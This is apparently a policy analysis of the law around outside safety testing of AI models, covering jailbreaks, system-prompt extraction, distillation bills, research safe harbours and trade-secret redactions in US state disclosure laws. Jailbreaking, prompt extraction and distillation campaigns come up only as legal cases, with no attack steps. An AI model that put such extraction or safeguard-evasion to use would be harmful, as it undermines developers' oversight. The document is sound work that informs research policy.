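Both cases that contradict the theory's predictions about evaluators' access come from one company in one year, when public incidents had made outside evaluation unusually valuable to it. They count against a simple version of the theory, in which the risk of copying alone determines what a developer shows outsiders. A developer with no such incidents and no public pledge to keep might still behave as the simple version predicts.

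## May researchers test a model without the developer's permission?

Few outside researchers will ever get the access METR had at Anthropic, so most test the product that any customer can buy. This is usually lawful in the United States. Asking a chatbot dangerous questions through one's own account is probably not a crime, and a developer would struggle to win much money by suing over it. But the developer can close the account without a court's approval. Congress is considering laws against model extraction that would create little direct legal risk for most American researchers but may encourage developers to monitor and exclude more of them.

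### What the terms of use forbid

Anyone who opens an account agrees to the developer's terms of use. OpenAI's terms have forbidden customers to reverse engineer its services, to bypass rate limits or safety measures, and to use its models' output to develop competing models. Other developers' terms are similar.

Ordinary safety testing can breach all of these rules. A red-teamer who finds a jailbreak has bypassed a safeguard. A researcher who works out a model's hidden dimension from its outputs is arguably reverse engineering it. Someone who uses a closed model's answers to train a small filter for dangerous text may be building a competing product if the developer sells its own filter.

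In September 2024 OpenAI emailed warnings to some users who had asked its new o1 model about its hidden reasoning. One of them was Marco Figueroa, who managed a bug bounty programme for generative AI at Mozilla. He complained that the warning got in the way of his safety testing.

### Why the terms are hard to enforce

Henderson and Lemley argue that many of these terms might be unenforceable, partly because copyright probably covers neither a model's weights nor most of its outputs. The developer can still sue for breach of contract, but federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would give a company much the same control as a copyright. Partly for this reason, a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims in 2024 against Bright Data, which had collected public posts from the site. Other courts have let contracts restrict copying that copyright law would allow, so a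 developer might have a better chance in another court. Henderson and Lemley expect clauses against building competing models to be even harder to enforce than clauses against harmful uses.

"The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions" found in 2025 that no model developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms. OpenEvidence's suit against Pathway did include a claim for breach of terms, but Pathway was a competitor and the suit ended before any ruling. A developer that sued an academic over a jailbreak would also have to show what the jailbreak had cost it, which might be very little.

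Henderson and Lemley think there are good reasons not to enforce many of the terms, including their effect on good-faith research. They admit that this leaves developers with fewer ways to stop misuse. They propose that legislatures, rather than companies, decide which uses of AI are harmful and restrict them.

None of this helps a researcher whose account the developer has closed. A company can generally stop serving a customer without proving a breach or a loss. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could produce near-copies of film stills. He opened new accounts to continue, and the company banned those too.

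A researcher whose account is suspended cannot repeat an earlier test on the next version of the model. If a laboratory shares one account, everyone in it could lose access. Researchers who know this may choose milder questions or study a different company's model. Nobody knows how often they do so, because nobody can count the studies researchers decided not to attempt.

### Computer-intrusion law

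The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main American law against hacking. It forbids people from accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the authorisation they have. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorisation, a jailbreak could be a federal crime.

The Supreme Court made that reading much less likely in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to search for his work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorisation, because the law concerns which parts of a computer people may enter, not why they enter. On this reasoning, a customer who may send prompts to a model does not exceed their authorisation by sending a forbidden one. However, the Court left open whether a contract could put part of a computer off limits without a technical barrier.

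A year earlier, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal trial court had ruled that researchers would not violate the CFAA by creating fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination, even though this breached the sites' terms. Since 2022 the Justice Department has also told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, though a civil suit usually requires a loss of at least $5,000. The policy also defines security research as work on security flaws, so a test of whether a chatbot gives racist advice might not qualify.

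Researchers face more risk if they return after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a company had accessed Facebook's computers without authorisation when it carried on after Facebook had sent it a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP address. A banned researcher who opens another account under a false name is in a similar position, so a test that was probably lawful before the ban might not be afterwards.

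### The ban on circumventing technical locks

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress wrote it with DVD encryption and similar locks in mind. A company can sue for up to $2,500 per act without proving how much it lost. Criminal penalties apply only to people who act wilfully and for financial gain.

Section 1201 probably doesn't cover most jailbreaks, because it protects locks on copyrighted works, such as the developer's code, while a safeguard that makes a model refuse a question controls what the model writes. Section 1201 is more likely to cover extracting a system prompt, because a long prompt written by a person may be a copyrighted work and the model has instructions to hide it. OpenEvidence made such a claim against Pathway, but the court never ruled on it.

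Every three years, the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from the federal ban on bypassing access controls on copyrighted works. One exemption protects good-faith security research, but only if the researcher lawfully acquired the device that runs the program or has permission from the computer's owner. A closed model runs on the developer's computers, so a researcher would need the developer's permission to rely on the exemption.

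In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption for studying generative AI, including work on bias and other harmful outputs that are not security flaws in the usual sense. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported protecting such research. The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed its advice.

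The Office concluded that the problems researchers described came from companies' control of their own online platforms, rather than from section 1201. It did not dismiss the research as unimportant, and suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act. This reasoning is convincing, because an exemption from section 1201 would have protected researchers from a lawsuit that nobody had brought against them, and developers could still have closed researchers' accounts. But the refusal left some uncertainty, which matters to a university's lawyers deciding whether to approve a project. The current exemptions run until October 2027, when the results of the next round are due.

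### A safe harbour for good-faith research

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a March 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that developers make two promises. More than 300 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

The paper proposes that developers make two promises. Under the first, a legal safe harbour, a developer would agree not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Software companies have made similar promises to security researchers for years. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect the same researchers from losing their accounts. Because developers may favour researchers who flatter them, the paper suggests letting universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies. Alternatively, a developer could explain each suspension and let the researcher appeal.

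If developers promised not to suspend researchers' accounts, people trying to copy a model would claim to be researchers. This objection has become more serious since 2024. Anthropic has said that distillation campaigns often used education and security research accounts, and a promise not to suspend such accounts would make it easier for the campaigns to continue under the guise of research.

Supporters can reply that the protection would depend on how people behave. A researcher who gave a real name, registered the project in advance and reported the results would be easy to tell from a company using thousands of false identities, and the promise could exclude anyone who trains a commercial model on the outputs. This reply is stronger for the legal promise than for the technical one, because a court can examine someone's conduct afterwards, while a developer may have to decide within hours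 whether a burst of queries is research or copying. Independent registration would help developers decide if the registering body checked identities carefully, but someone would have to pay for those checks.

Developers have since adopted parts of the proposal. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, goes furthest. Signatories promise not to take legal action or technical retaliation against the outside evaluators they allow to study released models. In return, the evaluators must not disrupt the service, must protect users' data and must follow the developer's disclosure procedure. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard promise for AI research that its clients can adopt.

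Both depend on the developer's consent, so they offer little to a researcher the developer would not have chosen. Under the Code, the developer selects the evaluators by its own published criteria. Each company also decides whether to make HackerOne's promise and which of its systems to include.

### American policy on distillation

Officials in Washington have mostly treated model extraction as a problem of foreign theft. On 23 April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, which describes industrial-scale campaigns, mainly from China, to distil American models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the memorandum commits the administration to sharing information with companies and coordinating defences. Johnson's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reports that a senior White House official accused Moonshot AI in July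 of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its Kimi K3.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names six Chinese companies and describes how they access American models through resellers, cloud providers and shared subscriptions. It also calls distillation itself a legitimate and useful research technique, which matters to safety researchers because they sometimes train small models on the outputs of large ones.

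The government already has some power to punish distillation. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy research institute IAPS, recommends considering both the Entity List and a 2022 law on the theft of American intellectual property. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List for distillation.

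### Four bills

None of the four main bills on extraction had become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | What counts as extraction | Whom it reaches | Protection for research | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Taking a closed model's capabilities without permission to build or improve another model, by evading controls, using false credentials or breaking terms that forbid such training | Foreign persons from any country | Only for training that the terms or the owner allow | A House committee approved it 43–0 in April |
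| BLADE Act (S. 5252) | Almost the same | Foreign persons from any country, but nobody located in the United States | The same | Introduced in August and sent to the Senate Banking Committee |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (S. 5105) | Systematic querying or automated extraction designed to distil, replicate or reconstruct a model's capabilities | No penalty for extractors; it protects organisations that cooperate against them | None specifically for research | Introduced in July |
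| AI Cyber Defense Act | A federal standards agency would write the definition | Voluntary standards aimed at entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | The agency would have to separate attacks from legitimate sharing | Announced in October |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) sets two requirements for extraction. The person must take a closed model's capabilities without permission in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". They must also bypass access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that specifically prohibit this use. Officials may infer the purpose from the number and pattern of the queries, their focus on particular capabilities, their timing relative to another model's development, or the coordinated use of several accounts.

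The government would identify foreign extractors and the foreign companies that sell them fraudulent accounts, and publish a list of the extractors. A committee of officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, though only for attacks discovered after the first assessment. The president could also freeze any property they had in the United States.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted unanimously to send an amended version to the full House (*Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). In June its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, tried to attach the measure to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) gave the Commerce Department the main role that the original bill had given the State Department. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the act. On 4 December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell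 Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that three export-control bills were being added to the defence bill. All three concern chips or the machines that make them.

The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act) uses nearly the same definition but leaves the government less choice about punishment. Commerce must add the extractors it identifies to the Entity List, and the president must freeze their property. The president can waive either penalty by certifying to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest. The Senate sent the bill to its Banking Committee, whose chairman, Tim Scott, is one of the sponsors.

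Companies can break antitrust law by discussing their customers or agreeing on joint restrictions. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would exempt them when they share information in good faith solely to deal with serious AI security risks, including distillation by countries such as China and loss of human control over AI. The exemption would cover any two or more non-federal organisations, so evaluators could use it to warn several developers about the same flaw.

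The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit the "testing, or evaluation" of AI if they first notify the Justice Department in writing. An agreement to postpone a dangerous experiment could be sensible, but one that restricted outside testing would be harder to defend. The companies would have to prove in court that security was their only real purpose, and the attorney general could seek to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall. But the public could not obtain the notices, so outsiders might not know that there was an agreement to challenge.

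The proposed AI Cyber Defense Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the sharing that helps open models develop. This could be the most important of the four definitions for researchers, because companies might build their monitoring around it.

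### Would the bills make safety research illegal?

The House bill and the BLADE Act would not cover most black-box testing. Jailbreaking a model to see what it will say falls outside both, even if it breaks the developer's terms, because the researcher is not trying to build or improve another model. It is less clear whether the bills would cover an attack like the one Carlini and colleagues carried out on OpenAI's models, which recovered part of a model to demonstrate a weakness rather than to make a product.

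Some safety research involves training another model. For example, a researcher might copy a closed model's deceptive behaviour into an open-weight model, whose internal activity they can study. If the developer's terms specifically forbid training on its outputs, this training fits the definition. The developer could authorise the training, but the researcher would then need its permission.

Nationality and location decide who could face penalties. Neither bill allows the government to list or sanction an American researcher for extraction. The BLADE Act treats everyone located in the United States as a US person, so a Chinese doctoral student in Boston would also be exempt. The House bill, as introduced, does not define a US person, so that student's position is less clear. A British academic working in London could count as a person of concern under either bill, because both include any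 foreign person who carries out an extraction attack. The bills would allow the government to pursue a foreign university laboratory, though this is unlikely because its complaint is about DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

The sanctions create a different risk for American researchers. If the government froze the property of a company such as DeepSeek, Americans could not do business with it without permission. Wilful violations of the underlying sanctions law can bring up to 20 years in prison. Paying to use the company's API would probably be illegal. Downloading its weights for free might be legal, because that law exempts informational materials, but whether weights qualify is unsettled. The bills target the makers of many of the best open-weight models, so if passed they could hinder white-box research, even though they don't mention it. The Treasury could remove this risk for published weights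 by issuing a general licence, which gives everyone permission in advance.

### Identity checks and monitoring

Developers can already monitor customers more closely without a new law. Zhou reports that in October 2026 Anthropic introduced a feature called "preserved thinking", which restricts users' ability to change the history of a conversation, to stop people from extracting the model's reasoning. But safety researchers often write part of a conversation themselves to see how a model behaves in situations that would rarely arise naturally. The feature may make some of these tests harder to run through the API. OpenAI's API changes in 2024 had a similar effect.

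Monitoring software also flags researchers by mistake. Suppose a developer has 100 accounts that belong to extractors and 1,000 that belong to researchers, and its software flags 90% of the extractors and 5% of the researchers. It would flag 90 extractors and 50 researchers, so more than a third of the flagged accounts would belong to researchers. Losing an account also harms a researcher more, because a doctoral student may have only one, while an extraction campaign with thousands can carry on without it.

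The bills could make this worse. Officials may infer extraction from signs that also appear in a careful evaluation, such as many queries focused on one capability. A developer that wants to cooperate with the government has a reason to watch for these signs. Under the information-sharing bill, a developer could warn its competitors about a suspicious account. That would help against extraction campaigns that move from one company to the next, but a researcher wrongly suspected by one developer might lose access to several. The bill requires companies to limit how they use the information they receive, but it does not require them to tell the account holder or hear an appeal.

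This is a prediction, and the effect could be small. Developers already had strong commercial reasons to look for distillation, so they might monitor just as closely without new laws. Better standards from NIST could even reduce the number of innocent people they flag.

### The case for the bills and for changing them

Supporters of the bills argue that distillation lets foreign companies avoid most of the cost of developing a model. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the standards bill, told Johnson that rivals could stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5 to 10% of the spending. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says the House bill would close a loophole in American controls on chip exports, because a company that distils a model needs fewer chips than one that trains its own from scratch.

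They also cite safety, since a distilled model can keep dangerous abilities while losing the original's safeguards. Harrigan's co-sponsor, George Whitesides, says that every month in which rivals cannot steal American progress is another month to build safeguards. Whether the delay improves safety depends on how developers use the extra time. If the laws slow down Chinese developers, the best open-weight models may also fall further behind closed ones and become less useful to outside researchers as substitutes.

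Both safety organisations and companies support the information-sharing bill. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists Google, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund among the bill's supporters. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, says companies that can cooperate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent".

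The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, agrees that existing law is unlikely to be enough. Campaigns that use thousands of fraudulent accounts probably violate the CFAA, but it doubts that current laws can deal with coordinated operations linked to foreign states. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, sets out four changes the think tank wants before Congress passes the House bill:

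- Congress should define extraction as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic copying. Terms of use are private contracts that companies often change, and breaking them should not lead to federal sanctions.
- The government should publish a summary of its evidence against anyone it lists, since much of that evidence would come from AI companies.
- The law should include explicit safe harbours for open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing.
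- The government should explain how its own AI development fits the rules, because the military may want to train around the refusals of commercial models.

The first change would help researchers most. As the House bill stands, a developer could widen the reach of federal sanctions by rewriting its terms. Under a test based on fraud, a foreign academic who used one account under a real name would be safe, regardless of the terms. But a researcher who opened a second account under a false name after a suspension might still be committing fraud, so the safe harbour would need to specify whether it covered that case.

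The safe harbour would limit what the government could do to a researcher, but a developer could still close the researcher's account. Congress could also require developers to give reasons for suspending a registered researcher and to hear an appeal, though none of the four bills does so. The 2024 proposal suggested that developers take both steps voluntarily.

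## What happens when disclosure laws exempt trade secrets?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish information about catastrophic risks. All three let a developer remove its trade secrets first. The developer decides what counts as a secret, and none of the laws sets up a procedure for anyone to review that decision. European law and American chemical law also protect trade secrets, but they let a public body check what companies withhold.

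### What the state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which it defines as models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish two kinds of document:

- A frontier AI framework describes how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures unreleased weights, uses outside evaluators and manages the models it runs internally.
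- A transparency report comes out with each new model. It summarises the developer's risk assessments and their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

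SB 53 does not require developers to publish weights, training methods or full test results, or to give anyone access to test a model. A developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but it could probably comply by saying that it seldom uses them. The law's definition of deployment helps evaluators a little because it excludes giving someone a model mainly to evaluate it, so testing before release does not trigger a transparency report.

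Developers send other information to the state in confidence. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and normally summarise the risks from internal use every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public. Lawmakers made them confidential instead, according to a California Legislature analysis, and the public cannot get them through a records request.

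New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect in January 2027 and repeats much of California's SB 53 almost word for word. But it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while SB 53 requires them to describe only how they approach it, and it gives them 72 hours to report most incidents.

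Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which has similar publication rules and adds a yearly independent audit starting in 2028.

### Who can see or contest a redaction?

Under all three laws, a developer may redact what is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the original for five years.

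None of the laws names an official who may read the unredacted original during those five years. In California only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. An attorney general could argue that a redaction was unnecessary and therefore broke the law, and could probably get the original through an investigation or in court. But they would first need some reason to suspect the redaction. A researcher who suspects a redaction can complain to the state but cannot sue under the statute.

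New York's law was stronger before the amendment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes requirements to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and to have an annual audit. The amended text contains neither requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also notes the loss of the audits. However, the amended law lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services consider further reporting and publication rules, including rules on sending frameworks to the office. That may allow the office to ask for unredacted copies.

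In Illinois, auditors see the unredacted documents, but the developer can make them read these on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. Auditors check compliance with the part of the law that contains the redaction rule, so an auditor could report that a redaction was unjustified. But the developer may redact the auditor's report too before sending it to the state. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The law exempts any unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected that some would reach officials anyway.

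The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the developer.

An employee may be the attorney general's best source of information about a danger. California forbids contracts that stop employees who manage serious risks from telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Illinois adopted similar protection, but New York did not. The protection covers employees, so it is unclear whether an outside evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement could rely on it to report the same danger.

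### Redactions on record

The best-documented redactions come from risk reports that Anthropic publishes under its own safety policy. Anthropic has published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53.

The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so a reader cannot tell from that page what the appendix was about. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a review of its misalignment section by one of the company's Claude models. Anthropic had redacted one incident in full. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review rated this incident among the most informative about the models' alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair, which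 makes them hard to dismiss even though a model is not an independent reviewer of its developer.

SB 53 would allow the same redaction in a document it covers if the developer could not describe the incident without revealing a trade secret, however much the incident mattered to safety. METR used a broader test when it reviewed the redactions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It considered what kind of information Anthropic had removed and whether the stated reason was right, which is roughly what the state laws make developers explain. It also asked two questions that the state laws don't require anyone to ask: whether each redaction struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and society's interest in transparency, and whether it affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

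Developers can also avoid redactions by leaving information out of a document in the first place. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers a section with no redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to assess, but the section relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and a staff survey. SB 53 requires only summaries, and a developer can leave a detail out of a summary without telling anyone, whereas it must describe and justify a redaction. The redaction rule may therefore lead developers to write vaguer documents rather than heavily redacted ones. The main safeguard is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which does not apply to reasonable statements made in good faith.

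Even an honest description of a redaction may tell readers little. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR wrote that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

### Hattingh's objections

*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) criticised the exemptions while bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan were still drafts. One objection is that a developer could lawfully hide a fact that the public needs to judge a catastrophic risk. For example, a company that invents an efficient safety test, which any rival could copy once it knew the basic idea, could redact the whole test, and outsiders would have no way to judge whether it worked.

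Companies may also redact information that is not a trade secret. The legal definition is broad, and courts usually decide whether something qualifies only after someone sues. Until then, a company can withhold an embarrassing fact as long as it can plausibly argue that the fact is a trade secret.

Hattingh proposed two changes. The first would bar developers from using trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks. Developers could still redact that information for security reasons, and the law could expressly keep model weights exempt. The second would require developers to submit their redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge a claim after letting the company reply and suggest another way to disclose the information.

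The final laws adopted neither change, and in one respect they are weaker than the drafts.

| Hattingh's point about the drafts | The laws as passed in California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|
| Developers may redact facts that are essential for judging risk | Still true in all three |
| Nobody has to verify a redaction | Still true of state officials; Illinois auditors could comment from 2028 |
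| Outside California, the attorney general may ask for the original | Neither New York nor Illinois kept an explicit right to it |
| Some bills demand specific details of tests, which developers could then redact | Less of a problem, because the laws mostly ask for descriptions and summaries |
| The exemptions could make later disclosure laws harder to defend | Still possible, though New York has warned developers that it may require more |

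Hattingh considers the public-interest limit the more important change, but the review procedure looks like the better place to start because it would deal with false claims of secrecy without revealing real secrets to rivals. The attorney general, or an expert working for the state, could read a secret test in confidence and tell the public whether it was adequate. Only something like the public-interest limit would satisfy scientists who want to check the test themselves.

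### How a promise of secrecy can bind later lawmakers

Hattingh's other objection concerns the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to be allowed to sell pesticides. Congress changed the confidentiality rules twice, and the Supreme Court treated the data differently depending on when Monsanto had submitted it. The Court asked whether the company had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, roughly, that it spent money or handed over the data in the justified belief that the government would not reveal it.

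| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said then | Could publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | It made no promise of confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The EPA would not disclose data that the company had marked as a trade secret | Yes |
| After September 1978 | The EPA could publish data on health, safety and the environment | No |

The Court left the law in force, although Hattingh describes the Court as striking down part of it. The Court told Monsanto to seek compensation from the federal government if it lost a protected secret through publication. A takings claim may therefore make a disclosure law expensive for the government without invalidating it, if the company has a way to get compensation.

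The First Circuit went further in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish them if this could reduce risks to public health. The court blocked the law. Although no official had promised the companies secrecy, the court found that they could reasonably expect it because, as Hattingh explains, American law had historically let them keep their ingredients secret. This is hard to reconcile with how the Supreme Court treated Monsanto's earliest data, when the absence of a promise counted against the company. The First Circuit's ruling does not bind federal courts in California, New York or Illinois, but lawyers there can cite it.

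SB 53 gives developers a stronger expectation of confidentiality for some documents than for others. It lets them redact what they publish, but doesn't guarantee that this rule will last. The confidential summaries of internal risks are more like Monsanto's data from 1972 to 1978, because the state exempts them from public-records requests and requires its officials to protect them. A later law that made the 2026 summaries public would be easier to challenge than one that required developers to publish new assessments of new models.

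New York can consider more publication rules, which also makes it harder for a developer to claim that it relied on the current ones. California lawmakers gave a milder warning, stating that they intend "to create more transparency" and may need further legislation.

The danger is probably smaller for AI than for tobacco. A cigarette recipe can stay valuable for decades, while many AI training methods lose most of their value within a few years. Even if states could never publish the documents they receive today, they could require disclosure for future models and soon have the information that mattered most. A court that followed the tobacco case might object even to that, on the ground that AI companies had always kept such information secret. Hattingh's advice to set expectations early is therefore sensible, though failing to do so would not rule out disclosure later.

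A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to post high-level summaries of their training data. In December 2025 xAI sued to stop the state from enforcing it, arguing partly that forced publication would take its trade secrets.

States could avoid some of these challenges by offering something in return for disclosure. Hattingh cites a federal bill that would protect developers from some liability if they published safety information, and would let them redact trade secrets only if these were "unrelated to the safety" of the product. Permission to do business may not be enough of a benefit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government could not treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit and demand part of the crop in return. The Court distinguished raisins from Monsanto's dangerous pesticides, so a court would have to decide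 whether an AI model is more like the raisins or the pesticides.

### What Europe does differently

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and gives the European Commission's AI Office access to the results. The Office can ask for documents. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. These powers took effect in August 2026.

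Under the EU AI Act, a developer cannot withhold material from officials on the grounds that it is a trade secret, but the officials and the experts they appoint must keep it confidential. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

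Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model, both unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. They also agree to use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or a proper search finds nobody suitable. After release, they must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to a version with the fewest safeguards, along with any written reasoning the model produces. The exception for similarly safe models applies to this requirement too.

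The European public may not see much more than Californians do. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice publish only summaries, and only when needed to address serious risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Meta refused to sign the Code. It must still obey the AI Act but can choose another way to comply.

Europe has a different system for academics who study social media. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the person belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and will publish the results free of charge. The regulator then orders the platform to provide the data.

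The platform can object within 15 days if access would seriously endanger its security or its trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide. According to the Act's preamble, commercial interests should not be a reason to refuse data that the research needs. The platform can therefore influence how a researcher sees its data, although it does not choose the researcher.

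Article 40 provides data about platforms and does not clearly cover model weights, but its procedure could still work for AI. A university laboratory outside METR's arrangements with Anthropic could apply to a regulator, and the developer could propose supervised access instead of handing over files. The regulator would need staff who could judge whether a developer's technical objections were genuine.

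### Chemical companies have to justify their secrets

In the United States, the Toxic Substances Control Act, which Congress tightened in 2016, already requires chemical companies to explain why most of the confidential information they give the EPA deserves protection. The EPA reviews claims to hide the identity of chemicals on the market, and at least a quarter of most other claims. Protection normally lapses after ten years unless the company justifies it again. The law generally does not protect health and safety studies, except for details that would reveal how a company makes or mixes a product.

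A 1986 law on hazardous chemicals goes further in letting outsiders object. A company that hides a chemical's identity from the public must still tell the EPA what the chemical is and why its identity is a trade secret. Anyone may petition the EPA to review the company's claim, and the law set a $25,000 penalty for frivolous trade secret claims. Doctors and nurses who need the identity to treat patients can get it under a confidentiality agreement, and in an emergency the company must tell them before they sign one.

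Both laws separate the danger of a product from the way a company makes it, which is harder to do with AI. A chemical company can publish a toxicity study without revealing its manufacturing process, but a convincing account of why a model is safe may include how the company trained it. Developers could more easily publish what went wrong in a test, with the training details removed.

| Law | Who first decides what is secret | Who can see the original | Who can overrule the company |
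|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The developer | Nobody by explicit right | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The developer | Nobody by explicit right, unless new rules provide one | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | The developer | An auditor whom the developer chooses | Probably a court; the auditor can only report |
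| EU AI Act and Code | The developer, for the public version | The AI Office and its experts | Secrecy is no ground for refusing the AI Office |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | The platform may object to a request | Researchers whom a regulator has approved | The regulator |
| US chemical laws | The company, which must give reasons | The EPA, and health workers in some cases | The EPA, subject to review by a court |

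California's developers face the least scrutiny of the six, and New York's will face about as little unless the new office uses its power. Illinois comes closer to the European approach because someone outside the company will read the originals. However, the public will see that person's findings only in a document the company can edit.

### Federal proposals

Congress could replace the state laws before most of them have had much effect. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment before formally introducing it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to a document from Trahan's office, it would "federalize"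 the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. AB 2013, California's law on training data, would lose its force.

The draft would keep the duty to publish a framework and raise the maximum penalty to $1 million per day. It would also require large developers to hire independent verification organisations, which the federal government would license and oversee, according to DLA Piper. Licensing could make auditors less dependent on their clients, because a developer could not hire the most lenient firm it could find. How well this worked would depend largely on whether the government could read the same material as the auditors.

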